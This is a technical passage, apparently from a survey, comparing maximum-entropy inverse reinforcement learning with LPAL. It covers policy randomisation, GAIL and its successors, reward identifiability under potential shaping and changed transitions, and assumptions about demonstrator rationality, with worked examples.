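With α = 1 and both colours bad, the learner crosses red on 27 per cent of trips. Its red gap is −0.17, so the entropy bonus has broken LPAL's guarantee that the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator. The guarantee holds again once α reaches ln 9, or about 2.20.

The reward weights in that column also connect the two methods. At α = ln 9 they are 0 for white and −2.20 for red, and at α = 10 they are −1.95 and −8.05. Both pairs satisfy the MaxEnt equation 3θ_white − θ_red = ln 9. As α grows, ln 9 becomes negligible relative to the weights, and their ratio approaches 1 to 3, the ratio of LPAL's adversary weights, 0.25 and 0.75. The adversary's weights do not depend on how often the demonstrator took red because that share affects only the ln 9 term, which has no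 effect on the ratio in the limit.

### Two sources of randomness

In the first column of the table, the policy remains random however small the entropy bonus is, because only a random choice at A brings both gaps to zero. In the second column, the deterministic white policy improves on the demonstrator in both features, so the policy is random only because of the entropy bonus and becomes less random as α grows.

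With finite weights, MaxEnt IRL's soft policy gives every available action some probability in every state, including states that no demonstration visited. That probability can be very small, such as under 0.7 per cent for an action whose soft value is 5 below another's in the same state. But if the fitted reward doesn't distinguish between actions, they all have equal probability.

MaxEnt IRL's probabilities predict what the demonstrator would do, so they should be spread out when the demonstrations leave the choice open. LPAL's probabilities are a hedge against an adversary who could choose whichever feature the learner had neglected. If all ten demonstrations go through white and both colours are bad, no hedge is necessary, so LPAL's policy always goes through white, while a MaxEnt policy learned with limited weights still goes through red occasionally.

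### How many random choices LPAL needs

For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that the corners of the set of occupancy measures correspond exactly to the deterministic policies. Ordinary planning maximises a linear function over this set, and a linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. LPAL maximises the smallest of k linear functions, one per feature. Its maximum may lie between corners, in which case the optimal policy is random, but the number of features limits how much randomness is needed.

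A policy's random choices can be counted by subtracting one from the number of actions it uses in each state it reaches, then adding up the results. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) calls this total the number of randomizations. A policy that uses three actions in one state and one action in every other state has two randomizations.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes, returns an extreme-point solution. Such a solution has at most one basic variable per equation, and all its other variables are zero. The limit for LPAL follows from counting:

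1. There are |S| flow equations and k gap constraints, which become equations when the solver adds a slack variable to each. The solution therefore has at most |S| + k basic variables.
2. The variable B is always basic, even when its value is zero, because it may take either sign and no constraint holds it at zero. That leaves |S| + k − 1 places for the occupancies x(s, a) and the slack variables.
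3. Every state that the learner reaches needs at least one positive occupancy. If it reaches all |S| states, at most k − 1 places remain for additional actions.

States that the learner never reaches do not raise the limit, because their flow equations place no restriction on the positive occupancies. A feature whose gap is larger than B lowers the limit, because its slack variable is positive and counts toward the number of positive variables allowed. The number of random choices is therefore at most one less than the number of features tied for the smallest gap. In the two-route example with both colours bad, the two features tie and the policy has one random choice, at A. When white is good and red is bad, only red has the smallest gap, so the policy is deterministic.

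On a grid of 48 by 48 cells with 64 regions, LPAL's policy needs at most 63 random choices, so it is deterministic in at least 2,241 of the 2,304 cells if it reaches them all. MaxEnt IRL would give positive probability to all four actions in every cell. With one feature per cell, LPAL's limit rises to 2,303 random choices, which guarantees a deterministic choice in only one cell.

Similar limits hold for constrained MDPs, which maximise one reward subject to bounds on other quantities. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses earlier work to show that an optimal policy needs at most one random action per constraint. LPAL needs at most k − 1 for its k gap constraints, because B is one of the variables that the count allows to be nonzero. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies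 the same kind of count to a measure of tail outcomes and finds that a single random choice is enough.

The solution can also be a mixed policy. According to *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), an optimal mixed policy for a class of MDPs with W constraints needs only W + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in exactly one state. LPAL's solution in the two-route example has this form, because the learner follows the white policy with probability 0.9 and the red policy with probability 0.1, and the two policies differ only at A.

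These limits all apply to extreme-point solutions, but a solver may return a solution that isn't an extreme point. Suppose there is a second corridor with three white cells and two uncoloured ones. If both colours are bad, any division of the 0.9 between the corridors is optimal for LPAL. The simplex method puts all of it on one corridor, which requires one random choice. An interior-point method moves through the inside of the permitted set and usually ends somewhere in the middle of the optimal solutions when there are several. It would then use both corridors and make two random choices. On a large map with many equivalent routes, it could make thousands more random choices than necessary.

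The proportions in such a policy may have no meaning. The standard interior-point path leads to the optimal solution with the largest product of positive occupancies. In this example, that solution gives the shorter corridor 0.36 and the longer one 0.54, only because the longer corridor contributes more variables to the product. MaxEnt IRL gives each 0.45 because their feature totals are equal. Some solvers end with a step called crossover, which moves an interior solution to an extreme point.

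Syed and colleagues used cvx, a Matlab package that normally passed such problems to interior-point solvers. They suggested that LPAL did worse than MWAL in their driving simulator because it does not break "ties" well when several policies are better than the demonstrator's. LPAL's objective does not distinguish between two policies that have the same smallest gap but very different gaps in the other features.

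### Acting optimally for the fitted reward

A user who doesn't want a random policy can discard it and plan with the fitted MaxEnt reward as if it were the true one. Ho and Ermon note that researchers evaluate many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms this way. The approach also suits route recommendation, where one good suggestion is more useful than a random draw. According to Rawat and Rust, the Google Maps study fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips for this purpose.

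In the two-route example, the optimal policy for the fitted reward always takes white. Its feature counts are (3, 0) instead of (2.7, 0.1), so it loses the guarantee of equal returns. No other reward would avoid this problem. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, observe that every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so planning for a reward cannot in general recover the solution when only a random policy solves the problem. A reward under which both routes tie would make the right mixture optimal, but it would make every other mixture optimal too.

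The change in return under the true weights w is

w·(3, 0) − w·(2.7, 0.1) = 0.1 × (3w_white − w_red).

The new policy is therefore better than the demonstrator if three white cells are worth more than one red cell, and worse if they are worth less. If the red cell is a hazard with a reward of −10 and white cells are neutral, the average return rises from −1 to 0. A policy planned for the fitted reward always makes the choice the demonstrator made more often, which helps only if the less frequent choice was a mistake. Planning could not lower the return in this way under the quadratic cost in the 2010 helicopter experiment, but it can under other rewards.

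Under the fitted reward, the optimal policy's expected reward is at least the random policy's, and exceeds it by at most the random policy's causal entropy. This is because the soft value V(s₀) equals the random policy's expected reward plus its entropy, and is never below the best achievable reward. In the two-route example, the improvement is 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22, and the entropy is 0.33. The bound applies only to the fitted reward. Switching from the random policy to the optimal one may change the true return by much more, as it does when the red cell is a hazard worth −10.

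Smaller changes also break the match. For example, doubling the fitted weights raises the probability of the white route from 0.9 to 0.988. LPAL's policy is just as sensitive. Always choosing its most probable action leaves a gap of −0.3 on white, and planning for the adversary's weights does not determine a policy, because both routes have the same value under them. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues instead average the occupancy measures of successive policies as the reward changes, which generalises what MWAL does.

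### Neural and sampled successors

Later methods relaxed three requirements of the 2008 papers: a linear reward, known transition probabilities, and a planning problem small enough to solve exactly. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the first by computing each state's reward with a neural network. If D_E(s) and D(s) are the demonstrator's and the model's expected visits to state s, the gradient is

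∇L(θ) = Σ (D_E(s) − D(s)) ∂r(s)/∂θ.

For a linear reward, ∂r(s)/∂θ is the feature vector φ(s), so the gradient is the same as the 2008 one. For a neural network, backpropagation computes the derivative. The method still needs known transition probabilities and repeated planning, but the likelihood is no longer guaranteed to be concave and, as with any non-linear reward, the learned policy is no longer guaranteed to match the demonstrated features. In simulated tests where 30 per cent of the demonstrated actions were random, the network performed about as well as the best existing methods on one benchmark, and better on another where the reward depended on complicated combinations of features.

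In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) kept the class of linear rewards but gave up the transition model and LPAL's guarantee of a global optimum. Their algorithm samples trajectories from the current policy, finds the reward in the class under which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator, and adjusts the policy slightly to do better under that reward. With LPAL's class of rewards, the worst reward is the feature with the smallest gap. They trained neural-network policies on problems with more than 600 continuous observation features, far too many for a table of occupancies.

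GAIL also drops the feature list. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and rewards the policy for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon tested it in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared it with behavioural cloning, which copies actions by supervised learning, and with the algorithm of Ho and colleagues, using either Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards or LPAL's.

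On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always achieved at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. It equalled the expert on a simulated humanoid, where behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent. On a four-legged robot, both linear classes produced policies that did worse than random actions, which suggests that the chosen features were inadequate for that task. Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on an arm-reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the simulator as training the experts on the true rewards. Ho and Ermon set the entropy bonus to zero on every task except arm-reaching, so in most of these experiments GAIL trained policies to match the expert's behaviour without rewarding entropy.

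Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, returned to the worst-case reward, learning it where GAIL learns a discriminator. In each round, their algorithm takes one small step to update the policy and one to update the reward, so it doesn't have to solve a whole planning problem. Over K rounds, the learner's total shortfall relative to the demonstrator grows in proportion to √K, plus an error from the limited number of demonstrations. A neural-network version performed about as well as GAIL.

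The maximum-entropy objective is still in use. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) builds on the 2008 path distribution and feature-count gradient. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also keeps a linear reward, so that analysts can see what each feature contributes. One feature records whether a fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device after a payment is refused. The payment company Ant International trains its fraud detectors on fraudulent sequences generated by the learned policy, and the researchers report that these sequences improved detection in offline and live tests.

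That system estimates feature counts from sampled sequences and adds an entropy bonus when it improves the policy. Because it penalizes the weights by (λ/2)‖θ‖², the policy's feature counts do not exactly match those of the demonstrations. When the separate limit on each weight has no effect, the fitted solution satisfies μ_E − μ(π) = λθ, so the mismatch is largest for the features with the largest weights. The policy chooses from a finite list of candidate payments, so only payments on that list have positive probability.

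*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* restricts the reward to reaching a single goal state, so estimating reward weights becomes inferring a goal. After practising on its own in a simulator, the agent infers the goal from one demonstration and pursues it without further training. The partition function matters here because a state that is easy to reach may appear in a demonstration whatever the goal is. The paper proves that an earlier method that omits the partition function can infer the wrong reward. The new method imitated experts better than the earlier one on simulated robot tasks, including some whose original rewards did not specify a goal state.

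## Can the demonstrator's reward be recovered from what either method returns?

Neither method's output is usually enough to recover the demonstrator's reward, even with unlimited demonstrations and a correct model of the demonstrator. MaxEnt IRL returns one of a set of rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well. If the form of the reward is unrestricted, this set has one free parameter per state. LPAL does not estimate the reward, because its dual weights describe an imaginary adversary rather than the demonstrator. The ambiguity in the reward is harmless while the learner stays in the demonstrator's environment, but if the transitions change, two rewards that fit the same demonstrations can make opposite actions optimal.

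### The rewards that fit a soft policy

Suppose the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus λ times causal entropy, where the temperature λ controls how randomly they act. The earlier equations had λ = 1. In general, the soft Bellman equations are

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′) | s, a].

Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives

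r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a].

If the demonstrator reaches every state, unlimited demonstrations reveal π. The learner also knows λ, γ and the transition probabilities, but it doesn't know V, which depends on the reward it is looking for. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function v of the state can take V's place. For any such v, the reward

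r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a]

makes π the soft policy, and every reward that fits π has this form.

Any v works. Adding γE[v(s′) | s, a] to both sides makes the right side λ ln π(a|s) + v(s). Dividing by λ, exponentiating and summing over actions then gives exp(v(s)/λ) on the right, because the action probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equations for this reward. Those equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the reward's soft value function and π is its soft policy.

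With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward has 50 numbers. The policy provides only 40 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing ten are the values of v. Adding a constant to v adds a constant to every reward, which affects no choice when the process runs forever, so only nine of the ten can matter. Cao and colleagues tested a problem of this size numerically, with a discount factor of 0.95, and gave the learner the exact policy. From six random starting points, the learner found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward.

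Setting v to zero gives r = λ ln π, a reward under which every state has the same value. An agent that cared only about its next reward would then behave as the demonstrator did. We therefore can't tell from the policy whether the demonstrator took an action for its own sake or because of where it led.

A soft policy contains more information than an optimal one. It shows how much better one action is than another, in units of λ, so doubling the reward would change the behaviour. If λ is unknown, the learner cannot determine the reward's scale.

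### Potential shaping and a change of transitions

The term v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a] is closely related to potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999. Potential shaping chooses any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along an infinite path, the additions sum to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀),

because each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. With Φ = −v, the expected addition for each state and action is exactly the free term in the formula of Cao and colleagues.

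Suppose an agent is either outdoors or indoors, and both places have a left and a right switch. The right switch always puts the agent indoors for the next step, and the left switch puts it outdoors. The discount factor is 0.5 and λ is 1. The demonstrator presses right 62 per cent of the time in both places. At least two rewards are consistent with this behaviour.

| State and switch | Indoor reward | Entry reward | Demonstrator's probability |
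|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, left | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Outdoors, right | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Indoors, left | 1 | −1 | 0.38 |
| Indoors, right | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |

The indoor reward gives 1 for each step spent indoors. The entry reward gives 1 for going in and −1 for going out. They differ by the free term with v = 0 outdoors and v = −2 indoors. Under the indoor reward, being indoors is worth 1 more than being outdoors, so pressing right has an advantage of 0.5 after discounting. Under the entry reward, pressing right gives 1 more immediately but leads to a state worth 1 less, so its advantage is also 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The soft policy is therefore the same under both rewards.

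Now suppose the two outdoor switches are swapped, so that left takes the agent indoors and right leaves it outside. The best plan for the indoor reward is to press left once and then stay indoors. The best plan for the entry reward, as the table defines it, is to stay outside and press the right switch forever, collecting 1 each time. If the demonstrator wanted to be indoors, this plan earns nothing. A soft planner presses the outdoor right switch 84 per cent of the time with the entry reward and 38 per cent with the indoor reward.

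This failure comes from attaching the reward to the switch. If the reward function instead added 1 for arriving indoors from outside and subtracted 1 for the reverse, it would be the indoor reward plus true potential shaping. The shaping terms cancel under any transitions, so the agent would still go indoors after the rewiring. But as long as the right switch always leads indoors, demonstrations cannot show whether the reward is for pressing it or for arriving.

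*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards that may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. A soft policy determines such a reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which is any change that keeps the expected reward of each state-action pair the same. S′-redistribution can therefore change the rewards of moves that never happen by any amount. In the original wiring, pressing left outdoors never leads indoors, so a reward of −1,000 for that event fits the demonstrations as well as any other. If the learner sees only trajectories, the rewards of moves that can't be reached from the start are undetermined too.

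Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward can fit the behaviour in the old environment perfectly and still have any expected value in a new environment wherever the transition probabilities differ. This result requires a reward that depends on the next state. When the reward depends only on the state and action, the ambiguity is smaller, with one free number per state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier analyses missed the extra ambiguity from next-state rewards because they did not allow such rewards.

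Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity about the reward harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Planning in the original environment meets this condition, because all the rewards that fit a soft policy have the same optimal policies there.

### What linear features add

Assuming the reward is a weighted sum of features rules out most choices of v. In the switch example, if the only feature records whether the agent is indoors, the reward must be w for each step indoors, and only w = 1 fits the demonstrator's 62 per cent.

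In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues tested a larger case, a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest. Its state combines the firm's capital with a productivity level that fluctuates randomly. With 400 states and 20 levels of investment, an unrestricted reward has 8,000 entries, and observing two firms that faced different volatility was not enough to determine them all. The researchers then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. Under that assumption, observing the same two firms was enough to determine all three weights exactly.

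How far the features narrow down the reward depends on which ones are listed. If the designer of the switch example lists both the indoor reward and the entry reward as features, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the demonstrations, so the reward is ambiguous again. If the list contains only the indoor feature but the demonstrator followed the entry reward, the learner still finds w = 1 and fits the demonstrations perfectly.

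When features are redundant, like the overlapping mileage counts in the Pittsburgh study, different weights can give the same reward. The problem is more serious when features that are independent in general are tied together in the demonstrator's environment, as the white and red counts are in the two-route example, because different rewards can then fit the same demonstrations. The white and red weights (0.73, 0), (0, −2.20) and (2, 3.80) all fit the demonstrations in that example. At a new junction with one white cell on one side and one red cell on the other, they predict that the demonstrator takes the white side 68, 90 and 14 per cent of the time, respectively.

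Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this problem by how sharply the fitting objective curves as the weights change. Where it curves strongly, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights. Where it is flat, no number of demonstrations helps. For a change of d_white and d_red in the weights of the two-route example, the curvature is

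0.9 × 0.1 × (3d_white − d_red)²,

which is the variance of the resulting change in a path's reward. It is zero whenever d_red is three times d_white, because both routes then gain the same amount. Potential shaping and changes to the rewards of unreachable states also produce flat directions.

### When demonstrations determine the reward

A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the same demonstrator reaches the new junction with one white and one red cell, and takes white three times out of four. These choices give θ_white − θ_red = ln 3, and the original demonstrations give 3θ_white − θ_red = ln 9. The two equations have one solution, θ_white ≈ 0.55 and θ_red ≈ −0.55.

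Cao and colleagues proved a general version for demonstrators who share a reward but face different transitions or discount factors. Each policy has its own set of consistent rewards, and the true reward lies in both sets. The demonstrations determine it up to a constant if the two environments are value-distinguishing, which means that the equation

v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a] = ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′) | s, a] for every s and a

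holds only when v or ṽ is constant. The tildes mark the second environment. If a non-constant solution exists, adding this term to the reward changes neither demonstrator's behaviour.

Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the test places I − γTₐ beside I − γ̃T̃ₐ, where I is the identity matrix and Tₐ is the matrix of transition probabilities under a. Stacking the results for all actions gives one tall matrix with 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2|S| − 1.

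#### Two discount factors

Cao and colleagues' theorem on recovering the reward from two distinct discount factors requires the environments to be value-distinguishing, although their abstract says that two distinct discount factors are enough. They prove that two discount factors always suffice only for a class of problems with quadratic rewards and linear dynamics. Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition for finite problems with the same transitions. When each action's transition matrix is subtracted from that of a fixed action and the differences are stacked, the resulting matrix must have rank |S| − 1. This means that only constant functions of the state have an expected next value that never depends on the action.

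The switch example meets this condition. Suppose a second demonstrator is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.5. If both demonstrators are rewarded for being indoors, the second presses right more often, 69 per cent of the time, because they value future time indoors more. If both receive the entry reward instead, the second presses right only 55 per cent of the time. Once indoors, they can earn nothing more without first taking the penalty for leaving, and this drawback matters more to a patient demonstrator. The second demonstrator's choices therefore distinguish the two rewards. In Cao and colleagues' numerical test, adding a policy with a discount factor of 0.25 likewise allowed the learner to recover the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

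The condition fails when a state variable evolves independently of the agent's actions. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous and prove that no number of demonstrations can then determine the full reward. A farmer's choices can't show how much the farmer enjoys rain, because the same amount falls under every policy. This gap is harmless as long as the agent can't control the weather.

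#### Rewards that do not depend on the action

A single demonstrator may be enough if the reward depends only on the state. The formula for r(s, a) must then give the same answer for any two actions a and b in the same state, so

λ[ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s)] = γ(E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, b]).

In the switch example, when a is right and b is left, the left side of the equation is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. The right side of the equation is half the difference between v indoors and v outdoors, so that difference is about 1, which gives the indoor reward.

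This determines the reward up to a constant only if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. Rolland and colleagues note that this is the same rank condition as for two discount factors. Cao and colleagues give a simpler version for deterministic moves. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one move from the same state. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states.

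An agent that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step fails this test, because every move takes it to a square of the opposite colour. Adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from that of every white square changes none of its choices. Letting the agent wait in place would link the two colours.

Some policies have no state-only reward that fits them, and the learner can check for this by trying to solve the equation above. But finding a solution doesn't confirm that the demonstrator's reward is state-only. The equation also has a solution when the demonstrator follows the entry reward, because they press the switches in the same proportions.

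#### A fixed deadline

A known deadline can substitute for a second discount factor. On the last step, only the immediate reward affects the choice. A demonstrator rewarded for being indoors would then press each switch half the time, while one given the entry reward would press right 73 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that a single demonstrator with a deadline is enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the learner knows any final reward, every state can be reached by the deadline, and the actions can vary the time spent in different states enough.

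#### How different the environments must be

With exact policies, any difference between the environments that satisfies the rank condition is enough, but with finite data a small difference may be useless. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs an example with two states, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step. In the first environment, actions don't affect the next state, so the demonstrator acts at random and the negative of the true reward fits perfectly. In the second environment, one action has a very slight effect. The rank condition now holds, but the negative reward still fits both demonstrators almost perfectly, and a small sampling error could lead a learner to choose it.

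The mistake matters in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to leave the rewarded state. A soft planner leaves on 34 per cent of its steps there with the true reward and on 64 per cent with the negative reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how far apart the two sets of undetectable reward changes lie. They prove that rewards learned from two sufficiently different environments transfer to any transition probabilities with limited loss. With one demonstrator, they can guarantee transfer only when the transition probabilities change slightly.

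### Using a recovered reward somewhere new

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in earlier work that perfect transfer across a range of environments that vary in every direction is guaranteed if and only if the learner knows the reward up to a constant. Transfer to a single new environment requires less. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with the old demonstrations works there exactly when a demonstrator in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward.

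In one experiment, a random wind pushed the agent around a grid. The reward was not identifiable because the wind was exogenous. Demonstrations from four demonstrators, each with a different distribution of winds, were still enough to plan optimally under other distributions, and a fifth demonstrator added no further information.

Villin and colleagues measured how well learners perform after seeing too few environments. They generated random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and no informative features. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten environments, either all from one environment or spread over several, and then tested it in 1,000 unseen ones. The table gives the worst loss over the unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the evenly diverse sets, every pair of environments differed substantially, while the unevenly diverse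 sets mixed similar and dissimilar environments.

| What the learner did | Evenly diverse training set | Unevenly diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Learned a reward in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Learned a reward from all ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learned a reward, choosing the most informative environment each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |

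A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than copying the demonstrator's actions, even though transfer is the method's main attraction. The theory explains why more data from the same environment would not have solved the problem. The bound on the loss in a new environment has two terms, and only one shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other depends on changes to the reward that matter in the new environment but have no effect in any of the training environments.

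In an experiment with 100 mazes, the learner often chose, as the most informative, mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that the ordinary cells all had the same reward. By choosing mazes this way, the learner needed only 20 demonstrations to reach the performance it reached with 100 when it cycled through all the mazes.

When no second environment is available, the analyst has to choose by convention among the rewards consistent with the demonstrations. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) do this explicitly by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. A common convention in economics is to give one action zero reward in every state. In the switch example, giving the left switch zero reward produces a third reward that explains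 the demonstrations, with a value of 0.5 for pressing right in either place. After the electrician's visit, an agent that plans for this reward also stands outside pressing the right switch.

Hao and colleagues ask how best to estimate the new policy from limited data once the analyst has chosen a convention. The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward and then plan with it, but errors in the reward carry over directly into the policy. They instead solve both stages as one problem, which cancels the leading part of that error. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported their analysis. The method makes the estimate more accurate for the chosen convention, but this accuracy is not evidence that the convention matches what the demonstrator wanted.

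### Why LPAL's guarantee does not need the reward

LPAL's guarantee holds under every reward in the designer's class, so it doesn't matter which of them is true. Potential shaping doesn't matter either, because both policies face the same start distribution, so shaping changes their returns by the same amount. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's geometric description, the shaping changes are perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures, so they can't affect the difference in return between any two policies in the same environment.

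In the switch example, suppose the agent starts outdoors and the designer gives LPAL both the indoor reward and the entry reward as basis rewards. The demonstrator's expected discounted total is 0.62 under each reward. LPAL returns the policy of always pressing right, which has a total of 1 under each. This policy beats the demonstrator by 0.38 under any permitted weights, even though the demonstrations do not show which reward the demonstrator followed.

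After the electrician swaps the outdoor switches, the same policy keeps the agent outside. The policy's total is now 0 under the indoor reward and 2 under the entry reward. The old guarantee no longer applies because the Bellman flow constraints contain the transition probabilities, which the swap changed. The occupancy measure LPAL chose satisfied the old constraints and describes behaviour the policy no longer produces.

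The designer can solve the programme again with the new transitions, but only has feature counts from the old environment. Here, the new policy presses each outdoor switch half the time and stays indoors once it gets there. Its total is 0.67 under both rewards, slightly more than the demonstrator's 0.62 before the change. If the demonstrator wanted to be indoors, going straight in would have earned 1. In a harsher environment, v* could be negative, and the learner might not reach even the old total. Both comparisons use the demonstrator's total from before the change, so they don't show how well the demonstrator would do in the new environment.

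## What does each method assume about the demonstrator's rationality?

MaxEnt IRL assumes that the demonstrator makes random errors, which become exponentially rarer as the reward they lose increases. Errors caused by a habit or a false belief break this assumption, and the method then treats them as preferences. LPAL has no model of errors. It relies on accurate feature counts and on the designer's knowledge of which features are good, and it guarantees only that the learned policy will do as well as the demonstrator, who may perform poorly.

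### Random errors that become rarer as they cost more

Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that a demonstrator's choices become exponentially more likely as their value rises. Such a demonstrator picks the worse of two options with probability 1/(1 + exp(c)), where c is the difference in value. The demonstrator therefore picks the worse option 27 per cent of the time when it is worse by 1 unit of reward, 10 per cent of the time when it is worse by 2.2 units, and about once in 150 choices when it is worse by 5 units.

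This assumption lets MaxEnt IRL use imperfect demonstrations, which margin-based methods handle badly. For example, MaxEnt IRL can attribute the one red journey in ten to chance.

However, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then infers how bad an error is from how often the demonstrator makes it. Suppose a driver runs a red light at one junction in a thousand because of a distraction. If stopping and driving on are the only options, the fitted reward for running the light is ln 999, or about 6.9 units, below the reward for stopping. A driver whose attention lapses at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes, could dislike running the light a thousand times more and still produce the same data.

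### Random paths and random actions

There are two common ways to make this assumption precise. In the path model of 2008, whole routes compete with each other, and a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In the action-based model, which Ziebart and colleagues used for comparison, only the actions available at the current state compete:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a)),

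where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards.

Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One road from A is route 3, and the other later forks into routes 1 and 2. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-based model, the two roads have the same optimal value, so each gets 50 per cent. Routes 1 and 2 share their road's half equally, so each gets 25 per cent. The action-based probabilities change on the return trip. If all three routes leave B separately, for example, each gets one third.

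The causal version of MaxEnt IRL gives the same probabilities as the path model here because moves always succeed. Its soft value for the road with the fork is ln 2 higher than the value of either route beyond it, which doubles the odds of taking that road. The table adds two cases with unequal rewards.

| Rewards | Model | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Path | 33% | 33% | 33% |
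| All equal | Action-based | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Routes 1 and 2 better by 0.3 | Path | 36% | 36% | 27% |
| Routes 1 and 2 better by 0.3 | Action-based | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Route 3 better by 0.3 | Path | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Route 3 better by 0.3 | Action-based | 21% | 21% | 57% |

When routes 1 and 2 are better than route 3, the action-based model still makes route 3 the most common. Ziebart and colleagues criticise the model for giving too little probability to routes through areas with many branches, an effect that researchers on sequence models call label bias. Under the path model, the demonstrator sets off towards the fork 60 per cent of the time even when route 3 is better, so the worse first action is the more common one.

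A learner that assumes the wrong model will infer preferences the demonstrator doesn't have. If all three routes are equally good and the demonstrator follows the action-based model, the demonstrations split 25–25–50 across the routes, and MaxEnt IRL assigns route 3 a reward ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than the other two. The path model predicted the Pittsburgh taxis' routes slightly better than the action-based model did.

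### The temperature

Both models can include a number β that controls how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value).

At β = 0 every choice is equally likely, and as β grows the behaviour approaches optimal. β is the inverse of the temperature λ that multiplied causal entropy in the previous section. Brown and colleagues call β the inverse temperature, while Skalse and Abate call it the temperature.

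If the reward weights can take any size, β affects only their scale. It matters more when a prior or a limit fixes the size of the weights, because β then determines how strongly each demonstration shifts the learner's beliefs. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that the white route is better by 1 or that the red route is better by 1, and the first demonstration takes the red route. That demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of red by 2.7 if β = 1, and by about 22,000 if β = 10. With β = 10, if the demonstrator chose red by mistake, the learner is almost certain of the wrong answer until more demonstrations arrive.

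Simulations suggest that slightly underestimating the expert's rationality, β, is better overall than overestimating it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated gridworld experts at four values of β, from random to optimal, and gave the learner the wrong value. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a less reliable expert than the real one.

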